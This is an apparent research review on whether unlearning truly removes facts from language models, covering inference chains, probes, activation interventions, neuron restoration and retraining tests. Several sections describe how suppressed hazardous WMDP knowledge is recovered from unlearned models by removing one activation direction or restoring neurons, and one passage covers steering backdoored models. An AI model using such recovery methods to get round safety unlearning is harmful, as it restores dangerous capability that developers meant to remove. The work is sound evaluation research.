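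They therefore replace the rules with a judge. A program gathers facts that might link the target's subject to its object in up to three steps, then prompts the unlearned model to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to whether each is true. It keeps the facts for which the model answers "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. OpenAI's o4-mini then rates from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts support the target. They measure the effectiveness of unlearning as the average proportional fall in this rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

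One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, past the limit. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441). The judge inferred the target fact from these two claims. The inference isn't valid, since a company can own buildings by many architects, but it is a sensible guess.

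Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on 200 real facts per model. In most settings, counting the related facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% compared with judging the target alone, and in more than half it lowered the score by over 30%. Some of the largest percentages come from settings where unlearning had barely worked. For NPO on Llama 3 with training on plain sentences, counting the related facts lowered the score from 0.181 to 0.010, or 94%. With training on questions and answers, the score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, or 15%, and the model still answered 94% of questions about unrelated neighbouring facts as before. The model retained only 6% of the supporting facts in that setting, so forgetting had spread to them even though they weren't targeted.

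The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 cases. The students sometimes overlooked inference routes among 50 to 100 facts, and the judge sometimes missed an inference that took several steps. A harder problem is that the targets are public facts, which o4-mini may already know. Wei and colleagues read its reasoning in 50 cases and found no sign of outside knowledge, but Chalmers's warning about written reasoning applies too. Replacing the real names with invented ones would be a better check.

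### Removing one fact from each route

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use these ideas to decide what to remove. Their method, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that support the target, then computes a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. Facts are weighted more heavily when the model has higher confidence in them. If a model assigns 95% confidence to Xavier being Camila's husband and 60% to his being Wyatt's father, DUMIC removes the second fact.

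They chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with especially many supporting chains. A chain scores 1 if the model has lost any fact on it, and otherwise scores the proportional fall in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. These are the averages for gradient ascent:

| Model | Facts removed | Score for breaking chains | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
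| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | Targets and all support found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | Targets and all support found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

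On Gemma, removing all the support changed every neighbouring answer and reduced the reasoning score to zero, but the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. The model seems more likely to have lost the ability to answer in the required format than to have forgotten all the neighbouring facts. This may also explain the perfect score of 1.000 for breaking chains.

The minimum cut avoided this collapse, but its scores don't show how many targets became impossible to infer. They average over chains, and a single intact chain is enough to recover a fact. If unlearning breaks nine chains out of ten, the score is at least 0.9 and the target may still be deducible. The search also found no valid chain for 7% of the targets on Gemma, although the books' relationships contained valid chains for all of them. On Qwen, increasing the number of targets from 50 to 200 lowered the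 score averaged across five methods from 0.99 to 0.73.

### Questions that use the forgotten fact as a step

Deep unlearning concerns premises that remain in a model after a conclusion is removed. A model may also keep giving conclusions after a developer removes a premise they depend on. For example, if Elon Musk asked a developer to remove information about him, the model might stop naming him as Tesla's CEO but still say where Tesla's CEO was born.

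*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that join two to four facts, usually including one that the researchers had tried to remove. For Llama 3.1 8B, NPO with extra training on the retain set cut accuracy on the single facts from 99.2% to 66.8%. If the model could answer a longer question only when it could still answer the targeted fact on its own, accuracy on the longer questions should have dropped from 98.1% to about 66%. It dropped to 90.0%, and part of that drop was general damage, because accuracy on similar questions with no targeted fact also fell, from 98.3% to 95.4%. On Phi-3.5-mini, the same method cut single-fact accuracy from 89.1% to 36.6%, while accuracy on the longer questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

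These figures record whether the right answer ranked first among the model's predictions. Llama's written answers to the longer questions contained, on average, only 29.2% of the reference wording before unlearning and 29.1% afterwards. Forgetting therefore failed to carry over by either measure, but the high ranking scores don't mean that Llama could usually work through the steps in writing.

A correct final answer also doesn't show that the model kept the intermediate fact it was meant to forget. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the model has to name the continent of the home country of Castres Olympique, a French sports team. The original model placed the team in the United Kingdom and still answered "Europe". A model may also have learned the conclusion separately, since many texts mention Tesla's CEO and Pretoria together. A better test would use combinations of facts that never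 appeared together in training and questions with many possible answers.

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, which splits a question into simpler ones and refuses to answer if the unlearned model assigns too low a probability to any intermediate answer. It lowered Llama's accuracy on the longer forget-set questions from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 86.2% on those it should still answer. The original model supplies the intermediate answers, so the developer has to keep running a model that still contains the knowledge. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that MUNCH does not erase the knowledge from the weights.

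The measured effect of unlearning also depends on the form of inference tested. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* compares six forms, including chains, elimination ("A or B; not A; so B") and reasoning back from a false consequence ("if A then B; not B; so not A"). On Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the weight changes learned from the forget set lowered accuracy by 63.5% on chains but only 27.6% on reasoning back. Gradient ascent lowered it by 88.6% on reasoning back and 33.3% on elimination. A developer who tests only chains could miss a leak. However, some of the differences may come from the questions themselves. A model can answer "Camila's child is Noah or Wyatt, and it isn't Noah" without knowing the fact, so elimination scores need to be compared with a reference model's.

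*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from public databases of facts, shows why the original model's score matters too. It scores forgetting as one minus the overlap between the model's reply and the right answer. On questions that join several facts, NPO raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.582 to 0.998, but the model was already getting much of this material wrong before unlearning. On the same questions, NPO raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.112 to only 0.406. After NPO, Llama scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.209 on questions that reverse the fact.

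Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, adds training that preserves facts closely related to the target. It scored 1.000 on Llama for both direct questions and questions that require combining several facts. They take this as deep unlearning, but the score measures only the model's replies. If some of the preserved facts together imply the target, someone could collect them from the model and infer it, and the unlearning would have failed by the standard of Wu and colleagues.

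### Regaining a concept from the prompt

Through in-context learning, a model can also perform a new task from a description or examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do.

They separate basic facts, which they call axioms, from the concepts built out of them, which they call theorems. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras, and the concept of a cat stays too. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. In their notation, if M is the original model, M̂ the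 unlearned one and X̂ the forgotten material,

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

The argument applies even to a reference model that was never trained on data about tigers, so better unlearning cannot answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to be imperfect too. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on *UnUnlearning*, similarly argue that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to limit the behaviour of generative models.

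*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, and how much its argument matters depends on what the user has to supply. A definition is enough to restore the concept of a tiger because the model already has the parts and only needs to combine them. But a definition of "Camila's child" won't produce the name Wyatt unless the model also has facts that lead to him. If the user has to type in the name, the model has revealed nothing. Shumailov and colleagues therefore exclude privacy from their argument and apply it to content that developers don't want a model to produce at all. For that content, the question is how much of the answer came from the prompt, which is also the question when attackers bring their own documents.

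### Whether the closure standard asks too much

A natural objection is that being able to deduce a fact is different from knowing it. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem, and a model with both facts about Xavier may never connect them. If this objection is right, a model can fail the test for deep unlearning even though it doesn't know the target fact.

The objection seems right about the word "know", but a developer may be promising something else. If the real Camila from our earlier example asks for her family ties to be erased, it won't comfort her that the model has never inferred them, because anyone can infer them by asking it two questions. For judging that kind of promise, deductive closure is better understood as a limit on what people can recover from the model than as a theory of what the model knows.

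Deep unlearning is also a stricter standard than retraining. A reference model trained on everything except the sentences that state who Camila's child is would still learn both facts about Xavier, so it would fail the test even though its training data never stated the target fact. For the model to pass, the developer would have to put one of those two facts in the forget set too. One of them, that Xavier is Wyatt's father, concerns two people who may not have asked for anything to be removed.

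When a fact can be inferred from general knowledge, preventing the inference can quickly damage other knowledge. Wei and colleagues point out that a model made to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano could still deduce it from knowing that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Removing the second fact to hide a single fact about Mount Fuji would damage the model's knowledge of geology. Choi and colleagues leave open how many steps of inference unlearning should follow, and warn that going too far could be catastrophic because all knowledge may be connected.

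Minimal sets answer part of this worry, since the developer has to remove only one fact from each route and can choose the least useful. The answer works less well for evidence that merely makes a fact likely. There may be dozens of weak clues that someone is a CEO, and no single one whose removal settles the matter. Wei and colleagues deal with this by setting a tolerance, γ. Unlearning succeeds if the judge's rating f of how well the remaining knowledge G supports the target e is low enough:

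f(G, e) ≤ γ

The definition doesn't set a value for γ. One reasonable choice is the rating the judge would give using the facts a reference model has. A developer who meets that limit has removed whatever the forget set contributed, without having to remove knowledge of geology as well. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the forget set was too small, and the developer should state which other facts must be removed and the downsides of removing them.

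### What better reasoning does to a passing score

Because f depends on the judge, the same model can pass with one judge and fail with a better one. Suppose an inference takes three steps. A reasoner that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the inference in about 22% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 86%. The reasoner doesn't have to be the unlearned model. A user can collect facts from a weak model and give them to a stronger one, so keeping the weak model from reasoning well offers little protection.

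The problem is more pressing for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can combine the two facts about Xavier without being asked to, and the name may appear in the steps even if the model then refuses to answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) therefore aims to remove the target from these steps as well as from the answers.

*REDaCT* (2026) goes further, stating that unlearning should prevent a reasoning model from indirectly reconstructing forgotten information in its traces. Its formal definition is weaker. It requires only that the forget set have no remaining influence on the traces or answers and that the model keep its performance on the retain set. A model that works out Wyatt's name entirely from the retained facts about Xavier meets this definition but fails the stated aim. As models get better at such deductions, developers will more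 often have to choose between the aim and the definition.

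## Looking for the fact inside the model

An unlearned model can fail every question about the Ross family and every inference test while its weights still hold the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. On the stored-content conception, which resembles the representationalist view of belief, that model still knows the fact. To check whether the fact is still there, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network and decide which pattern would count as the fact.

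### Knowledge as ranking the right answer first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that works for a model's outputs and its internals alike. They take a question and a set of plausible answers, and use some scoring method to give each answer a number. How well the model knows the fact, according to that method, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

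K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

If the question has several wordings, K is the average over them. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 when K is 1 and 0 otherwise.

External scoring methods can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of the answer, its length-normalised probability, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use the model's activations. Their internal method was a linear probe, which takes the activations for a question and a candidate answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.

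Suppose these are the scores for five answers to the question of who Camila's child is:

| Answer | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt (correct) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Noah | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Emma | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Liam | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ava | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By output probability, Wyatt ranks above only two of the four wrong answers, Liam and Ava, so K is 0.5, and greedy decoding would produce Noah. The probe ranks Wyatt above all four, so K and K* are both 1. Because this definition considers only the order of the scores, it counts the knowledge as perfect even though the probe's score of 0.30 means that it rates even the right answer as probably wrong.

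Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method. They looked for it in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions per model on people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model mark them. The true answer did not come up for 64% of the questions, so they added it by hand. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions, so it could not have learned the test facts from its own training.

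The probe gave a higher K than any external method for all three models and all four types of question. On average it was 40% higher than the best external score (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was true worked fairly well, often even for answers it was unlikely to write.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the answer also had to have a probability below 1% and no other wording of it could have come up. Repeated sampling of the kind leak@k uses would rarely find such answers.

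One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two correct answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Output probability ranked three pairs correctly, asking Gemma whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, but it scored "Volvo" at 0.080, only 0.015 above the wrong answer "BMW Group".

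Style may also explain part of the 9%. Every correct answer in the probe's training data matched a database entry exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which tends to produce odd wordings. A probe could learn to favour names that look like database entries, and in the test the true answer was often the only candidate taken directly from the database. On the other hand, the correct training answers were also the ones to which the model gave the highest probability. A probe that had only learned to recognise probable answers would have ranked the unsampled true answers low. Adding wrong candidates from the same database, in this case other people's spouses, would help to separate knowledge from style.

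None of these three models had undergone unlearning. If ordinary models hold facts that they almost never express, a model's failure to produce a fact after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Researchers who probed unlearned models directly have in some cases extracted the supposedly forgotten knowledge about as often as from the original models.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

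A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't know the fact. The probe may have learned the answers itself, or it may have found information that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

Researchers can use a control task to check whether a probe is memorising labels. They give each input an arbitrary label, for example by tossing a coin for every name, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The activations contain no information about the coin tosses, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which name got which label. If a probe is 90% accurate on a real property and 85% accurate on coin tosses, most of its success could be memorisation. Testing the probe on facts it never trained on, as Gekhman and colleagues did, also guards against memorisation.

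Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations in a specific way, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the output changes. These interventions can fail even where probes work well. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger, and Anthropic built a simple probe that detects when a model with a backdoor is about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues later tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing activations along a direction built from the same questions as that probe. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. So a direction can be useful for reading a model's state without being a good way to control it, although a failed push along one direction doesn't show that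 the model ignores the information altogether.

For a claim about forgetting, a successful intervention is stronger evidence than a successful probe. If someone changes one thing inside a model and it starts giving right answers to many unrelated questions, those answers must have been in the model already, because the change can't have contained them all.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a case of this kind in *Circuits Updates*, in a model that had not undergone unlearning. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they preceded each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

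They traced the fall in accuracy to attention, the part of the network that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every earlier token. The better they match, the more it copies from that token. Features that detect harm and features associated with refusal together weakened the match with the correct option, so less information from that option reached the point where the model chose a letter. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

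The harmful sentence reduced the number of right answers from 129 to 62, and the intervention raised it to 120. Turning down one feature on every question can't specify which option is right in 58 different questions. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and two-option questions are an easy setting. But anyone who had judged this model only by whether its accuracy was near chance, as researchers commonly do with WMDP, would have concluded that it lacked the knowledge, even though nobody had changed its weights.

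### What RMU does to activations

In 2024, two researchers examined Zephyr-7B before and after RMU to see how much of the method's effect came just from disturbing activations. On hazardous prompts, the two versions' activations were similar up to the layer that RMU targets, where they diverged sharply and their size jumped. The unlearned model's replies to these prompts were mostly line breaks and stray words.

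The researchers estimated the direction of the disturbance by comparing the average activations of the two versions, then stopped the unlearned model from using that direction. Its replies became coherent again, and it regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. If Zephyr regained the same shares of its lost accuracy, the scores that Li and colleagues reported would rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

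Much of RMU's effect is therefore shallow, because one disturbance shared by all hazardous text accounts for it. The rest may go deeper. In one case, the repaired model wrote fluently that the question had no answer, whereas the original model had given one. The researchers suspected that RMU had turned neurons once useful for hazardous topics into sources of the disturbance, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive. Removing one direction may also have repaired only part of the damage, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

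The result also suggests how Li and colleagues' probes, which barely beat chance on RMU models, could have missed knowledge that was still recoverable. A probe reads the disturbed activations, while the intervention lets the remaining layers process the input more as they normally would.

In August 2026, another experimenter repeated the test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. They were made with RMU, NPO, a variant of each, GradDiff (which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set) and IDK-AP (which trains the model to say that it doesn't know). The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

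| Method | Score after unlearning | Best score after removing a direction | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery | – |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery | – |

Removing random directions, or matched directions unrelated to the forget set, produced no significant recovery, and general-knowledge scores stayed flat. The result for ILU-RMU is especially informative because removing the direction associated with refusal had not changed that model's score. Something specific to the forgotten subject was therefore holding the score down.

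The percentages in the last column probably overstate how much knowledge came back. They are calculated from a baseline near 25%, but a model without the knowledge may score about 40% by using clues in the answer options, as with the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*. With a 40% baseline, RMU's 53.9% represents 42% of the original model's advantage instead of 57%, and IDK-AP's 42.1% represents hardly any. Removing the disturbance may have restored the model's ability to use these clues as well as its knowledge.

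The experimenter also read explanations for a sample of the answers that changed. For RMU, 40% of the explanations supported the right answer, 37% contradicted it or were incoherent, and the other 23% picked the right option without supporting it. But the rate of contradiction was also 37% on questions the RMU model had answered correctly all along, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Many of the bad explanations therefore resulted from the unlearning and were not a sign that the recovery was false. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its gain of 30 points is a poor measure of what anyone could learn from it.

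The negative results for GradDiff and NPO-ILU came from a search over 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each model. They could mean either that GradDiff and NPO-ILU remove more of the knowledge or that they hide it in a way that removing a single direction doesn't reverse.

### The 2026 neuron study

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared a larger set of methods using publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. It concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The figures below come from a Chinese press account of the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

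On the usual test, which asks for a letter, some unlearned models scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. On this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used probes and interventions to separate two stages in how models answer multiple-choice questions. The model first selects the content of an answer, then connects it to the letter it has to print. Unlearning that disrupted only the second stage would lower a WMDP score but leave the knowledge intact.

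The study's most striking figure, the 14 models, is based on the probability of an answer's text. This is an external score in Gekhman and colleagues' terms, not evidence from inside the network, because anyone who can see token probabilities can calculate it. Some of the surviving answers may also be harmless, since some of WMDP's cybersecurity questions test ordinary knowledge and the forget texts often don't contain the answer. A reference model that had never read the forget texts would probably also rank many of these answers first. The figure shows that the letter test exaggerated the forgetting, but not how much hazardous knowledge the 14 models kept.

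The internal evidence comes from neurons. In the models that Shone and Dunlap studied, each neuron has an activation that depends on the input. The neuron multiplies this activation by its own fixed output vector and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. According to 新智元, restoring a few dozen of them to their state before unlearning was enough, in several models, to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

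Restoring neurons means copying something from the original model, so the facts could have been in what was copied. A few dozen neurons is only about 0.01% of the total, but the study also found that removing a single fact could take as few as 44, so the amount copied isn't negligible. Neurons that bring back only one or two answers may have held those answers themselves, but if they bring back answers to many unrelated questions, it is much more likely that they were blocking knowledge stored elsewhere.

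An experiment with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, largely avoids this difficulty. In these models, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed the shift, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. A single direction can't encode which of four answers is right for hundreds of questions. The starting figures are below half, so if they cover the same questions as the main comparison, these models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of what they knew.

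The study describes two ways the methods lower scores. Some install what amounts to a backdoor, so that cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal computation, much as in RMU. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test work this way. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later training) act near the output instead. In these methods, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the network's layers, and the last few layers then suppress it.

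Those methods do this crudely, by taking neurons that are active on all text and increasing their activations by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times in the case of TAR. Amplifying neurons that respond to everything may help explain why such methods often damage a model's replies to harmless questions. It may also explain why removing a direction specific to the forgotten subject had no effect on GradDiff, which uses gradient ascent, though it fits less well with the 30-point gain that the same removal produced for NPO.

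Both mechanisms resemble Sungho Choi's imaginary object, which has a fragile structure and built-in protection. Experiments like these can't settle whether such an object is really fragile, but they identify the part that keeps it from breaking and show what happens without that part. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know this.

### How a network stores a fact

Facts can stay in the weights without showing up in activations, so Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of knowledge in the weights. They worked out which words the fixed output vectors of individual neurons would make more probable. For some vectors, these words clearly belonged to one concept, such as the names of characters and places in a particular series of novels. Common unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but damaging them directly impaired the model's knowledge of the concept.

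Such parametric traces have an advantage over behavioural tests because prompts and refusals cannot affect them. They are less reliable for determining whether a fact is gone. Unlearning can leave a vector intact but cut off whatever used to activate it, so the trace remains but the model can no longer use it. A developer could also erase the vector but leave copies of the same fact in other neurons.

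The second possibility is realistic because networks tend to spread facts across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons until a model got a fact wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, 新智元 reports, this took between 44 and 273 neurons. When they did this for the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It still had enough related knowledge to make a sensible guess, as one would expect if they had removed only the fact about who wrote the book.

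The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so the fact was spread across neurons but still readable. This is encouraging for checking whether a model holds a fact, but removing the fact may be difficult because facts share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds "John" to the output when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Damaging that neuron to reduce the model's hacking ability could therefore also impair its answers about the Bible.

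Researchers can get around this problem by deciding where a model will store knowledge before it learns it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with the research company AE Studio that adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the model can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology neurons learn from the text. Deleting those neurons after training removed the model's ability to predict virology text. This was about as effective as leaving that text out of training, and it did not harm general performance. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

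With GRAM, a developer knows what deleting the neurons should remove, because training kept the rest of the network from learning on those texts. To remove knowledge from an ordinary model, a developer has to find where it is stored, and if the search fails, the knowledge may be somewhere else. But GRAM's guarantee depends on someone labelling the training text correctly, and GRAM's developers measured success by how well the model predicts text instead of by what people could do with it. They also warn that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

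### Whether it matters if nobody can get the answer out

Someone who runs a model on their own servers might regard much of this as irrelevant, because their users can't read activations or restore neurons. If a fact remains in the model but never appears in 1,000 samples, it may make no practical difference to those users.

That is a fair reply for many facts, but one use of models doesn't require them to produce the answer. Suppose a private investigator has narrowed Camila's child down to five names. The investigator can ask the model about each name and compare the replies, without needing it to come up with "Wyatt". Gekhman and colleagues found that models were consistently better at this kind of checking than at writing the answer. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" almost no chance of appearing as an answer but, when asked whether it was correct, put the probability of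 "True" at 0.98. It gave "BMW Group" the same 0.98, so checking is fallible too, but it can still shorten a list. A developer can test for this ability without looking inside the model, by having testers propose answers as well as ask for them.

The reply fails when the weights are public, because anyone can then make the interventions described here, including people who would misuse methods that others published. A probe is still poorly suited to extracting a secret, because it needs labelled examples and a list of candidates to rank. It is more useful to a developer who has the original model, knows the right answers and wants to check whether unlearning worked. Someone who only wants the knowledge back will usually find it easier to train the model a little more.

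## Retraining tests and models that never saw the material

People often relearn a forgotten poem faster than they would learn a new one, so being unable to recite it doesn't show that no memory of it is left. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus turned this observation into a measure. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn each list again. If L is the original learning time and R is the relearning time,

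savings = (L − R) / L.

A list of syllables that took 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn gives savings of 40%, even if the learner could recall none of them before relearning.

In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished available memories, which are still stored, from accessible ones, which the person can retrieve at that moment. They had high-school students memorise words grouped into categories. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than students who did not, which suggests that the second group had stored words they couldn't retrieve unaided. However, someone who sees "farm animals" may write "cow" as a guess, so a correct answer after a cue doesn't always show that the word was stored.

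Retraining tests apply both ideas to unlearned models. If researchers train the model on the forgotten facts, the speed of relearning is a savings measure. If they train it on other facts, the training works more like a cue. For example, after training on the names of other people's children, a model might again be able to name Wyatt Ross as Camila Flores's child. Unless the training text contained clues to the answer, the name must have been in the model before the retraining.

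Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for single invented facts in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model first learned the right answers for some facts, while for others it trained on the same names and possible answers but never on the right pairing. Further training on unrelated facts then made it partly forget. It relearned the first group faster than it learned the second. It showed no such advantage on facts for which it had earlier learned a wrong answer, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. Relearning took about 18% fewer training steps than learning facts the model had never seen. The model still slightly favoured the right answers before relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

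Zhou could measure savings because he controlled what the model had learned. Someone testing whether a model has unlearned virology usually has no comparable model that never learned it, so a fast recovery is hard to interpret. The retraining might have uncovered facts that were still in the model or taught them again.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get round this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others. They start from a strict version of the stored-content conception. Let θ be the weights of the original model, U the unlearning method and Y the correct answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if and only if

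I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the year were 1949, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

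Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts (T) and test it on the remaining fifth (V). Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If the model regains the second date after retraining on the first, it must have kept the second date through the unlearning.

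There were four datasets, each with 628 facts in T and 157 in V:

- Years consists of events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is a broad exam-style test, which they divided into subject groups with little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of WMDP, without questions that overlap or test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning, while it had picked up the other three kinds of fact in pretraining.

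They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. They limited the loss of accuracy on the retain set to 5%.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, so the rate isn't the share of lost knowledge that came back. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%. The recovery rate is 88%, but a model that only guessed would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%. After the usual correction for guessing, the unlearned model in this example still has 80% of the original's knowledge. Retraining also brought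 back much of the accuracy on the dates after stronger unlearning with RMU, which had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. In an earlier version of the dataset, retraining did bring the answers back, but some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once they removed the duplicates. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the finding raises a problem for TOFU, whose invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning. A method that removes such facts may still only hide what a model learned in pretraining.

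Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining can find facts known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the layers where the model had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others, and retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%. But they concede that the test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one separately, in a different part of the network. Retraining therefore gives strong evidence that facts survived when it recovers many of them, and weaker evidence that they are gone when it recovers few.

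### Methods that survive the test better

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* offers an explanation for these failures. A model could become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France in many ways, such as losing that fact or losing its understanding of what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, unlearning the fact about Paris weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact. If unlearning mainly damages general concepts such as "capital", retraining on almost any related text will repair them, and the specific facts will return too.

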